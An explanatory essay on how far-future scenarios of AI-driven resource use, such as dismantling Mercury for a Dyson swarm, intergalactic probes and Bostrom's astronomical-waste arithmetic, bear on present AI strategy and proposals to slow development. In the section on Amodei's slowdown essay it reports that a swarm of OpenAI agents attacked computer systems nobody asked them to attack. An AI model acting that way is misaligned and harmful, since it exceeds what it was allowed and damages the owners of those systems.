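# How long-run scenarios of advanced AI's use of resources inform present-day AI strategy

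## What these scenarios are and how they are used to choose among actions now

Some researchers decide what to do about artificial intelligence today by working backwards from the distant future. They ask what very advanced AI could eventually do with the matter and energy of Earth, the solar system and other galaxies. They use the answer to judge which technical problems to work on, which laws and treaties to draft, and which topics deserve attention.

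*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes a typical argument. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and many materials that are scarce here are plentiful in asteroids and on other planets. If AI and robots make industry in space cheap, the first country or company to build it could dominate all the others without fighting, making a temporary technical lead permanent. The paper therefore recommends starting now on a legal framework for owning resources in space, because other countries can resist a seizure of those resources only while they are still strong enough. The case for doing this legal work in the 2020s depends heavily on the predictions about space industry and lasting dominance.

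### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In many of the scenarios, an "intelligence explosion" comes between the two. This is a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

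Existential risks include human extinction and other events that would drastically and permanently destroy humanity's potential for a valuable future, according to the *Macrostrategy Research Group* web page of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford. Humanity could lose that potential through lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to last. They take the far future to begin, say, a hundred years after the decision being considered.

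The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates in his book *Superintelligence* that it would support at least 10^85 computational operations, or about 10^58 human lives run as computer emulations.

How much anyone should care about such a number depends on their values. If their values are linear, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. The forum post *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives total utilitarianism as an example of a view with no upper limit on value, since enough happy people could add up to any amount. If their values are satiable, further resources soon add little or nothing. Someone who wants a long, comfortable life among friends would need only a tiny fraction of one planet's energy, so a second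 galaxy would not benefit them. The same person can hold both kinds of values, for example satiable values about their own comfort and linear values about the number of good lives.

### How much energy there is

Energy is the usual yardstick for these scenarios because nearly everything else, computation included, requires it. The figures below are rounded.

| Source | Power in watts | Compared with the row above |
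|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 10,000 times |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 2 billion times |
| A galaxy of about 100 billion stars | roughly 10^37 | tens of billions of times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that solar collectors covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise world energy use a hundredfold. Heat from energy use limits further growth on Earth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, regardless of greenhouse gas levels. An economy that kept growing past that point would have to put its machinery in space, which is why these scenarios move there so early.

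In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classing civilisations by the energy they command. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy. According to the table, humanity would need to multiply its energy use by about 20 trillion to reach Type II.

### From a scenario to a choice

The arguments from far-future resources to present choices mostly share a form that their authors seldom write out. The following version is an expository frame, not a formula from the literature:

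value of a future = resources reached × share put to use × value per unit

The first factor is how much matter and energy a civilisation reaches. The second accounts for resources left idle or wasted in conflict. The third is how much good each unit of resources does. This can be negative, because if the resources support suffering, reaching more of them makes things worse. In this framework, a present action matters by changing the probabilities of different futures. Its value is the sum of each future's value multiplied by the change in that future's probability.

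This example uses invented numbers for three possible futures. In the first, humanity dies out, and the value is zero. In the other two, civilisation reaches 1,000 units of resources and uses half of them. Each unit used is worth 1 in the mediocre future, for a total of 500, and 10 in the excellent one, for a total of 5,000. The probabilities are 20% for extinction, 70% for the mediocre future and 10% for the excellent one.

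A safety project that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, with that point split between the other two futures in proportion to their existing odds, adds about 10.6 to the expected value. An institutional project that leaves the chance of extinction unchanged but moves one percentage point from the mediocre future to the excellent one adds 45. Anyone with linear values should therefore prefer the institutional project, which adds more than four times as much.

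But suppose that values are satiable, so that nothing above a total of 500 counts. Both surviving futures are then worth 500, so the safety project adds 5 and the institutional project adds nothing. The ranking has flipped, although no probability or physical quantity has changed.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) multiplies two factors to get the expected value of the future. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a percentage of the best feasible future. As an illustration, he sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which gives an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Raising Surviving to 100% would increase this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% instead would increase it to 80%, a gain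 of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

That ratio compares two complete solutions, but nobody can deliver either, so a funder or researcher needs to know how much a year of work would change each number. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority. His "Flourishing" also combines all three factors of the frame above into one percentage. Separating them is useful because an argument for faster expansion is about reach, while an argument about digital minds is mostly about value per unit.

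Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view that nearly every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If that view were right, only reducing existential risk would matter, and there would be no need to compare the futures in between. The paper rejects it on two main grounds: different groups may divide future resources and use them differently, and the view does not hold up given uncertainty about morality and about the facts. A further worry is that the effects of any improvement made today, other than reducing existential risk, will fade over time. The paper replies that values and institutions might be locked in this century, but this reply is only as strong as the evidence for lock-in.

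Multiplying by "value per unit" also assumes that value adds up across a universe. Someone who judges a world by its inhabitants' average welfare rejects this, because on their view doubling the population at the same average doesn't make the world better. Additive reasoning fits most easily with longtermism, which *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes as the view that shaping the far future for the better is extremely important.

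The size of the numbers is another difficulty. Raising the chance of 10^58 lives by one part in 10^40 comes to 10^18 lives in expectation, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, yet no one could distinguish such a change in probability from zero. MacAskill worries that such abstract arguments may lead people astray, and he does not ask readers to abandon common sense for them. His caution seems right. Multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives is most useful when someone can explain, at least roughly, how an action would change the probability.

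In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to stay neutral between ideologies rather than start from a single theory of value. They ask only whether the prospect of superintelligence should lead people to give an aim more or less weight than they do now. Because AI could open up astronomical resources through self-replicating spacecraft, they argue that people of many persuasions should care more than usual about not squandering the opportunity. They also want more effort on AI safety and better ways to prevent a reckless race between developers. Their method doesn't show how much the weight on an aim should change, so it cannot settle how much present benefit to give up for any of these aims.

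### Four uses of a scenario

Authors write about far-future resources for different purposes, and an objection that is fatal to one purpose may leave another untouched.

The most modest purpose of these scenarios is to show that something is physically possible. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, calculated how a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. Their argument depends on the physics, not on whether anyone would want to send the probes. By itself, such an argument can show how much could be at stake, but not what anyone should do.

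Other scenarios are used to test what we value. MacAskill asks readers to picture utopia, and expects many to imagine a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we already want. He then suggests that the best feasible futures might exceed this common-sense utopia by far more than it exceeds the present. A reader who finds this absurd probably has satiable values. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the imagined future is likely.

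A scenario can also model a bargain. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler considers rivals who face a great expansion of resources. Because some of their desires can be fully satisfied and they could lose everything in a conflict, seizing a grossly unequal share may not be worth the risk. As with any economic model, its usefulness depends on how closely its assumptions about the parties match real governments and firms.

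Finally, a scenario may state a plan to aim for. The 2026 plan *AI 2040*, for example, proposes how to divide the galaxies. SpaceX has also stated a long-run aim. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. The company called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Even if each satellite drew a megawatt, together they would collect about a twentieth of the power humanity uses now, or one part in 400 trillion of the Sun's output.

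The commission gave its approval on 25 November 2026. The reported dispute was about more immediate concerns than the Kardashev goal. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) mentions objections over collisions, failed disposal and casualties, and the chairman's defence of the project on grounds of American economic leadership. The authorisation is also narrower than the headlines suggest. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* describes it as covering particular radio arrangements, with a first working satellite due by 2033 and the full million by 2040. The application included the Kardashev goal, but nothing in these reports suggests that it influenced the decision.

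Using a scenario as a plan needs a defence that the other uses do not, because people have to commit to a plan. MacAskill thinks committing to one particular vision today would be a great mistake, given how little we know about which futures are best. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state of society with low existential risk, many options still open and thoughtful ways of making big decisions.

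None of these uses is a forecast. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, and invite readers who think this is mistaken to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. Some authors do make forecasts alongside their scenarios. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. But that forecast is about the technology's arrival, and it could be correct even if the uses of resources in these scenarios, such as factories on asteroids, never happen.

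### Where this way of reasoning came from

Physicists did the earliest work on these scenarios, and it gave people little reason to hurry. In 1979 Freeman Dyson argued that no one could calculate the long-range future of the universe without including the effects of life and intelligence. In the 1980s Frank Tipler wrote about using self-replicating probes to settle space.

At the end of the 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. As it does, distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach, and stars meanwhile burn fuel that nobody is using. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković drew a practical lesson from this for transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human capacities. An early version of the paper appeared in 2002 in a journal that had until recently been called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

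Ćirković assumed that a civilisation wants as many moments of conscious experience as it can get, other things being equal. This is a linear value, and he conceded that the assumption was highly uncertain. He supposed that a future civilisation could turn a tenth of the energy in the light of the local supercluster of galaxies into computation, and calculated that about 5 × 10^69 bits of information processing go to waste in a century. He divided this by Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits for the complexity of a human being to get 5 × 10^46 potential lifetimes lost for every hundred years of delay.

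The division seems to overstate the number of lives. Dyson derived his 10^23 bits from the energy a person gives off in about one second of awareness, so the result is closer to a count of seconds than of lifetimes. Correcting for this removes nine powers of ten and leaves something like 10^37 lives. Even a billionfold error doesn't change the conclusion that delay forfeits an enormous number of lives. That may be reassuring, or it may show how little the conclusion depends on the details. Ćirković also added a function for existential risk to his formula, reasoning that a civilisation confined to one place is easier to destroy, and used it to argue for starting early. Bostrom's 2003 paper on delay gave risk a much larger role.

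Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which operated at Oxford from 2005 to 2024 and hosted and named this work. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines "macrostrategy" as the study of how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future, and credits Bostrom with pioneering it. *Macrostrategy*, the abstract of a talk by Bostrom (2016), describes the task as maximising the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions, for an altruist who values good equally whenever it is done.

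Forethought has produced much of the work of 2025 and 2026, and its focus has moved from whether humanity survives towards who gets the resources and what they do with them. Its *Moral public goods are a big deal*, for instance, examines how people with linear preferences could all gain by spending their shares on something everyone values. Few people work on such questions full time. In *Macrostrategy research*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI.

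## Could AI-run industry reach other galaxies?

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how humans could settle every galaxy within reach, starting from one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The paper uses this plan to show that travel between galaxies would take few resources. If so, aliens from millions of other galaxies have had time to get here, and their absence becomes harder to explain. The plan also bears on AI strategy, because it gives a rough idea of how fast industry could spread through space once machines no longer need human workers.

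The paper uses "exploratory engineering", which means designing things that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task. Its forecast for the necessary AI is "over the next few millennia", so placing the project in this century requires a separate forecast.

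### Taking Mercury apart

The plan needs a great deal of energy, so it begins with a Dyson swarm, which is made up of many solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output. The metal comes from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at its distance from the Sun, would provide about 4 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Most of the swarm would be thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines. In the talk *The far future of intelligent life across the universe*, Armstrong calls dismantling a planet the conservative assumption, compared with the more daring one that super-materials would be light enough to make it unnecessary.

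The first panels power machines that dig up rock and fling it into space. Factories there turn the rock into collectors, which beam power back to Mercury for more digging. The model behind this loop has four main inputs:

- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that hits them as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds, processing and waste.
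- Half the material is good enough to make collectors.
- Five years pass between digging up the rock and having a working collector in orbit.

On these numbers Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of it goes in the last four years.

### Why nearly all the digging comes at the end

A commenter on Jordan Stone's forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* offers a simpler version of the calculation. Suppose a colony of machines weighing 10^9 kilograms has to grow to 10^23 kilograms, roughly the mass of Mercury. That is a factor of 10^14, or about 46 doublings, which would take about four years at one month per doubling, or more than two centuries at five years per doubling.

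Stone replies that the paper's five-year build time is "essentially the doubling time", but that would make the paper's 31-year timeline impossible. The five years are a delay during which existing collectors keep working. One square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance from the Sun can lift about 33 kilograms of rock every second. Over five years, that provides enough material for some 670 square kilometres of new collectors, all of which are in orbit and powering further digging by the tenth year. Going from one square kilometre to a full sphere takes about 55 doublings. In the model, these take about 36 years, including the last five-year wait, so each doubling takes about eight months on average.

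Because the total removed doubles every eight months, most of the removal happens near the end. Four years contain six doublings, a 64-fold increase, so four years before the end the machines have removed only about a 64th of the planet. In year 25, more than 99% of Mercury would still be in place. If the first array were a thousand times smaller, the job would take only ten more doublings, or about seven more years.

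### Refining, heat and scarce materials

Stone's objection that the paper leaves out what it takes to refine materials and build infrastructure is only half right. Most of the energy in the model goes to processing and losses, but the model omits the factories. It counts only collectors and treats mines, refineries and launchers as available whenever there is power to run them. In reality, these would also have to multiply by a factor of billions, and whichever machine is slowest to copy would limit the growth rate. Stone suspects that the bottleneck would be something scarce, perhaps an ingredient of the onboard computers or the argon for ion thrusters.

 

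Heat is a worse problem. The model removes half of Mercury's mass in roughly the last eight months. Lifting that much rock takes about 7 × 10^22 watts, and the paper allots nine times that much to processing and losses. If a tenth of the energy for processing and losses became heat at the planet, Mercury's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. The paper mentions the difficulty of cooling the planet's core, but its schedule includes no limit on heat.

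If the machinery can instead withstand only about 700 °C and sheds heat only from the planet's surface, dismantling Mercury takes around 200,000 years with the paper's other inputs unchanged. Yet one year of digging at this slower pace would still provide enough material for collectors that capture some 30 million times the power humanity uses today, and the model reaches that pace after roughly two decades. Heat therefore greatly delays dismantling the whole planet but doesn't slow the early growth, which is what matters for decisions now. Mining many cold asteroids at once would ease the problem, because together they have far more surface from which to radiate heat.

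Stone also prefers asteroids, and thinks a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. The range comes mostly from re-running the 2013 model with asteroids in place of Mercury, orbits closer to the Sun, refining costs and different build times. Stone has not published the re-run, partly because it is unfinished and partly because Stone worries that it could be dangerous to announce that Dyson swarms are easier to build than people thought. When a reader asked what justified the confidence, Stone conceded that the range was "subjective opinion", and nobody else can treat it as more than that without seeing the model.

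The reader who did the doubling calculation thought that 20 years could be far too long, though the calculation ignored heat. Another reader, however, pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist, that the people working on its parts are scattered and underfunded, and that the gap resembles the one between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. The same reader noted that sending power across planetary distances would be difficult and that radiation would cause constant damage. These are good reasons to doubt any start date, but they are weaker evidence about how fast growth would be once a working loop exists.

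### Launching, braking and copying

Once the swarm is in place, the civilisation launches self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that does the copying, including its AI, weighs 30 grams. They reason from nature, where an acorn can weigh a gram and still build an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design.

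Magnetic launchers or lasers on the home side supply the speed, at an assumed efficiency of 50%. Stopping is harder, because the probe has to carry its own brakes. For a rocket the relation is

launch mass ÷ final mass = exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ u)

where v/c is the speed to shed as a fraction of the speed of light, and u is the effective exhaust speed, also as a fraction of the speed of light. For nuclear fission the paper puts u at about 0.04. Shedding half the speed of light then requires a mass ratio of about a million, so 30 grams of payload needs a launch mass of some 31 tonnes, which the paper rounds up to 35.

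| Brakes | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

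The six hours in the title is the slowest case in the table. It covers only the time needed to collect the energy, assuming a complete swarm that converts a third of the Sun's light, and not the time to manufacture about 1.5 billion probes. With the 500-tonne payload, the times rise to between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. In the last row, the expansion of the universe slows the probes down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

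A probe that reaches another galaxy lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, builds a new Dyson swarm and sends probes to the galaxy's other stars. Because probes leave each launch site for all its targets at once, two or three generations of copying are enough to cover nearly every reachable star.

"Eternity in Six Hours" names rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of its probe design. Both have exponential effects, so small errors in either can change the results greatly. For example, halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio (the probe's starting mass divided by its final mass), which would increase the fission probe's starting mass from 35 tonnes to about 30 million tonnes. Another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that a uranium chain reaction needs something like a kilogram of fuel even in good conditions. The probe would still be moving at about 14%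 of light speed when its total mass had fallen to one kilogram, so it would need another way to stop or a much heavier payload.

At 99% of light speed, hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. The paper estimates that about 31 probes must set out for one to survive the longest trip, and rounds this up to 40. Ten times as much dust would raise the 31 to about 10^15. Slower probes seem safer in this estimate, but it assumes that every probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe that thin would be 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium. A shorter, wider probe would hit far more dust, though it would also have room for a shield, which the paper leaves out. Dust is thicker inside galaxies, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

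Uranium is scarce, but Mercury should have enough to fuel the whole fleet. The planet should contain about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of it. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that the fission rockets burn, so the fleet would use about a third of the planet's supply.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) notes that a craft travelling between groups of galaxies must survive for millions of years and still be able to brake and build when it arrives. The paper suggests tough construction, self-repair and sending several craft. Extra craft help against random accidents but not against a flaw that every copy shares, such as a material that slowly decays, and no one can run a million-year test to check for such flaws.

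### The limit set by cosmic expansion

Even a perfect probe could not reach every galaxy, because cosmic expansion is speeding up. A beam of light that leaves today makes slower and slower progress past distant galaxies, and it never reaches those beyond a certain distance. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, as measured today, and calls the region inside it the "affectable universe". This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe.

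The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable. This is about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies within reach. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of them, a hundred million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group will remain within reach. Ord sees no cause to rush, although others consider the loss from waiting very large.

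Speed matters far more than the starting date. A craft that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light, so it reaches an eighth of the volume light can reach. At a tenth of light speed, it reaches a thousandth. Maintaining speed takes repeated thrust because the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so those launched at half the speed of light get only about 4 billion light years, half of what Ord's constant-speed rule would give. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, which is why their figure of 4.1 billion galaxies at top speed is lower than Ord's 20 billion.

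All these distances depend on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, staying constant. Ord says it is not settled that it will. If the acceleration stopped, the boundary might not exist, and a civilisation with enough time could reach more of the universe.

### From Mercury to AI strategy

The first few doublings of industry near the Sun matter more for present decisions than expansion to other galaxies. If AGI can run mines and factories without people, and can design the machines that copy them, energy use in space could exceed all energy use on Earth within decades of the first such system working. Institutions that expect to have centuries to settle mining rights would act too late. The late surge in growth also suggests that a small head start could become a large lead. But even with AGI, someone still has to design, launch and debug the first self-sustaining plant on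 Mercury, and the 2013 model begins after that work is done.

Whether anyone would go further depends on motives. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that it takes only one willing group, such as a religious movement, space enthusiasts, or dissidents who want to flee too fast to be caught. A government with no interest in other galaxies might still send probes to stop such groups or to keep rivals from getting there first. These motives make expansion more plausible, but the argument depends on no authority being able to control the launchers, and a swarm around a single star might be easy to police.

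The absence of any visible alien civilisation may be evidence that AI-run industry could not reach other galaxies. By the paper's count, civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us at half the speed of light if they had set out two billion years ago. Perhaps there were no such civilisations, or perhaps some limit on automation or long-distance travel stops everyone who tries, in which case it would stop us too. The paper argues that such a limit is unlikely because it would have to apply to every species. A law of nature would do so, though nobody has identified one.

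The paper ends by suggesting that if we are alone, we may have a duty to protect such a large future from risk. This argument is convincing only to someone who already thinks a future with settled galaxies would be valuable.

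## What a delay costs: Bostrom's argument from unused resources

If humanity could one day settle billions of galaxies, delay wastes energy, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss and argued that it is tiny compared with the loss from never settling space. He concluded that anyone who wants the future to hold as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than about speed. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, though later writers often use it for the loss from extinction.

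### How starlight becomes lost lives

The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom assumes that it holds about 10^13 stars and that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second. He also assumes that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 human minds at once, and the whole supercluster could run 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second.

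A second estimate, for readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, is based on an average star supporting ten billion biological people. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom knew of Ćirković's much larger figure but chose not to rely on it because no known technology could use all the wasted energy. The corrected version of Ćirković's figure, about 10^37 lives a century, is within a factor of ten of Bostrom's.

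Lost lives count as lost value only if further premises hold. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives usually are. One person's welfare must not count for less because many others are also happy, and a good life must count the same whenever someone lives it. He adds that the good could consist of things other than pleasure, such as friendship, character or beauty, as long as some significant part of it keeps adding up as the population grows. People with satiable values can reject the argument by denying this last condition.

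### The turn from speed to safety

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up settlement, even though bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

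The figure follows from a short calculation. Let r be the fraction of the cosmic endowment that each year of delay loses, and t the length of the delay in years. Let S be the chance that civilisation survives to use the endowment if there is no delay, and p the amount by which the delay raises that chance. The delay is worthwhile if

(S + p) × (1 − rt) > S

so the break-even delay is

t = p ÷ (r × (S + p))

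Since S + p cannot exceed 1, the break-even delay is at least p ÷ r. With p at 0.01 and r at one in a billion, p ÷ r is ten million years. If the chance of survival without the delay were only 50%, the break-even delay would be almost twice as long. One in a billion is also a cautious value for r, because by Ord's figures the reachable universe shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year.

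On these assumptions, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies a delay of at least ten million years. This is a break-even point, not a recommended wait, and it depends heavily on r, which has to include every loss from a year of waiting. Suppose that each year carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction from something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, and that advanced AI would end that danger. Then r is effectively one in 10,000, and a percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about a century. If people also care 1% less about the future with each year that passes, it justifies about one year. Bostrom says that his conclusion can survive some discounting of the future, and the waste may well remain enormous, but discounting makes the delay that each point of safety justifies much shorter.

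### The "extra year or two"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives as reasons that AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that if developers spent "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

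Amodei argues from dangers in the next few years, such as AI-run cyberattacks, and his case doesn't depend on the resources of distant galaxies. But the formula still shows how much the slowdown he requests would have to reduce existential risk to be worthwhile. If r is one in a billion, a two-year delay loses two billionths of the endowment, so the slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than two chances in a billion. If we include the 1-in-10,000 yearly risk from other causes, it has to cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. Anyone who counts all future lives equally and believes that the slowdown would greatly reduce existential risk should favor it on either figure.

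For such a person, nearly everything depends on whether p is positive, and it could be negative. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It could drive the work underground, into the military, or to less scrupulous countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. If a slowdown raises existential risk even slightly, it adds to the danger as well as delaying the benefits.

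The same question divides people who favour slowing down. In his 30 November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. His proposals include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

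Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. His group's model also suggests how little time the current proposals would buy:

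| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty, but they show that a company can wait six weeks without delaying dangerous AI by nearly that long. Gaining an "extra year or two" would take much stronger measures than those in the table.

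### If only people alive today count

The argument so far treats a person who never comes to exist as a loss. Many people reject that. On a "person-affecting" view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so leaving a galaxy empty deprives nobody.

Bostrom considered this view in 2003. If nobody now alive will live to use the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a very large disaster, though of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that medicine that halts ageing would let some living people benefit, perhaps immensely. Those people would need the technology to arrive safely and before they died, so someone with this view has to balance speed against safety.

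His 2026 paper turns that balance into a model. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now rather than never therefore lengthens the average life if

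(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The launch comes out ahead for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

A choice between launching AI now and never launching it leaves out the option of waiting for it to become safer. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that recommends waiting until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk of waiting. Bostrom's own model uses nearly the same rule, except that the risk of waiting is each person's chance of dying before the launch.

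The table below applies the rule to a case where the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Both figures are illustrative, not estimates. The eight-month wait comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other rows change only the loss from a year of waiting.

| What counts | Cost of a year's wait | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
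|---|---|---|---|
| All future lives | a billionth of the endowment | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |
| All future lives, with other extinction risks | a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction | 0.1% | 51 years |
| All future lives, discounted by 1% a year | 1% of the value | 9% | 8 years |
| People now alive, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% of them die | 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | about 0.75% of them die | 6% | 11 years |

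The last row shows a weakness in the model. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model's death rate is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most actually come late in life. At today's rate, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be a little shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. At the model's death rate, cutting the benefit of AI from 1,400 years of life to 60 also lengthens the best wait to about eleven years.

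The answer also changes when Bostrom varies his assumptions. For the same case, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. The wait drops to zero if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years if extra years of life bring diminishing returns. The results support the claim that people who care only about their own survival might rationally accept a substantial risk, but they vary too much with the assumptions to determine a launch date.

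About 124 million people, or 1.5% of those now alive, would die during Amodei's two-year slowdown. If a successful superintelligence would have saved them all, then on this view the slowdown has to cut the risk of extinction by up to 1.5 percentage points to break even. That is over seven million times the cut needed when all future lives counted. It is still a modest requirement if the risk is as high as 20% and the time is well spent.

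### Before or after AGI exists

Bostrom also asks when the delay should happen. He expects moderate safety progress before AGI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the AGI itself. Once they can, progress should be very fast for a few months, fairly fast for another year and slow after that. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to hurry towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. If AGI were available immediately, with a 20% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years.

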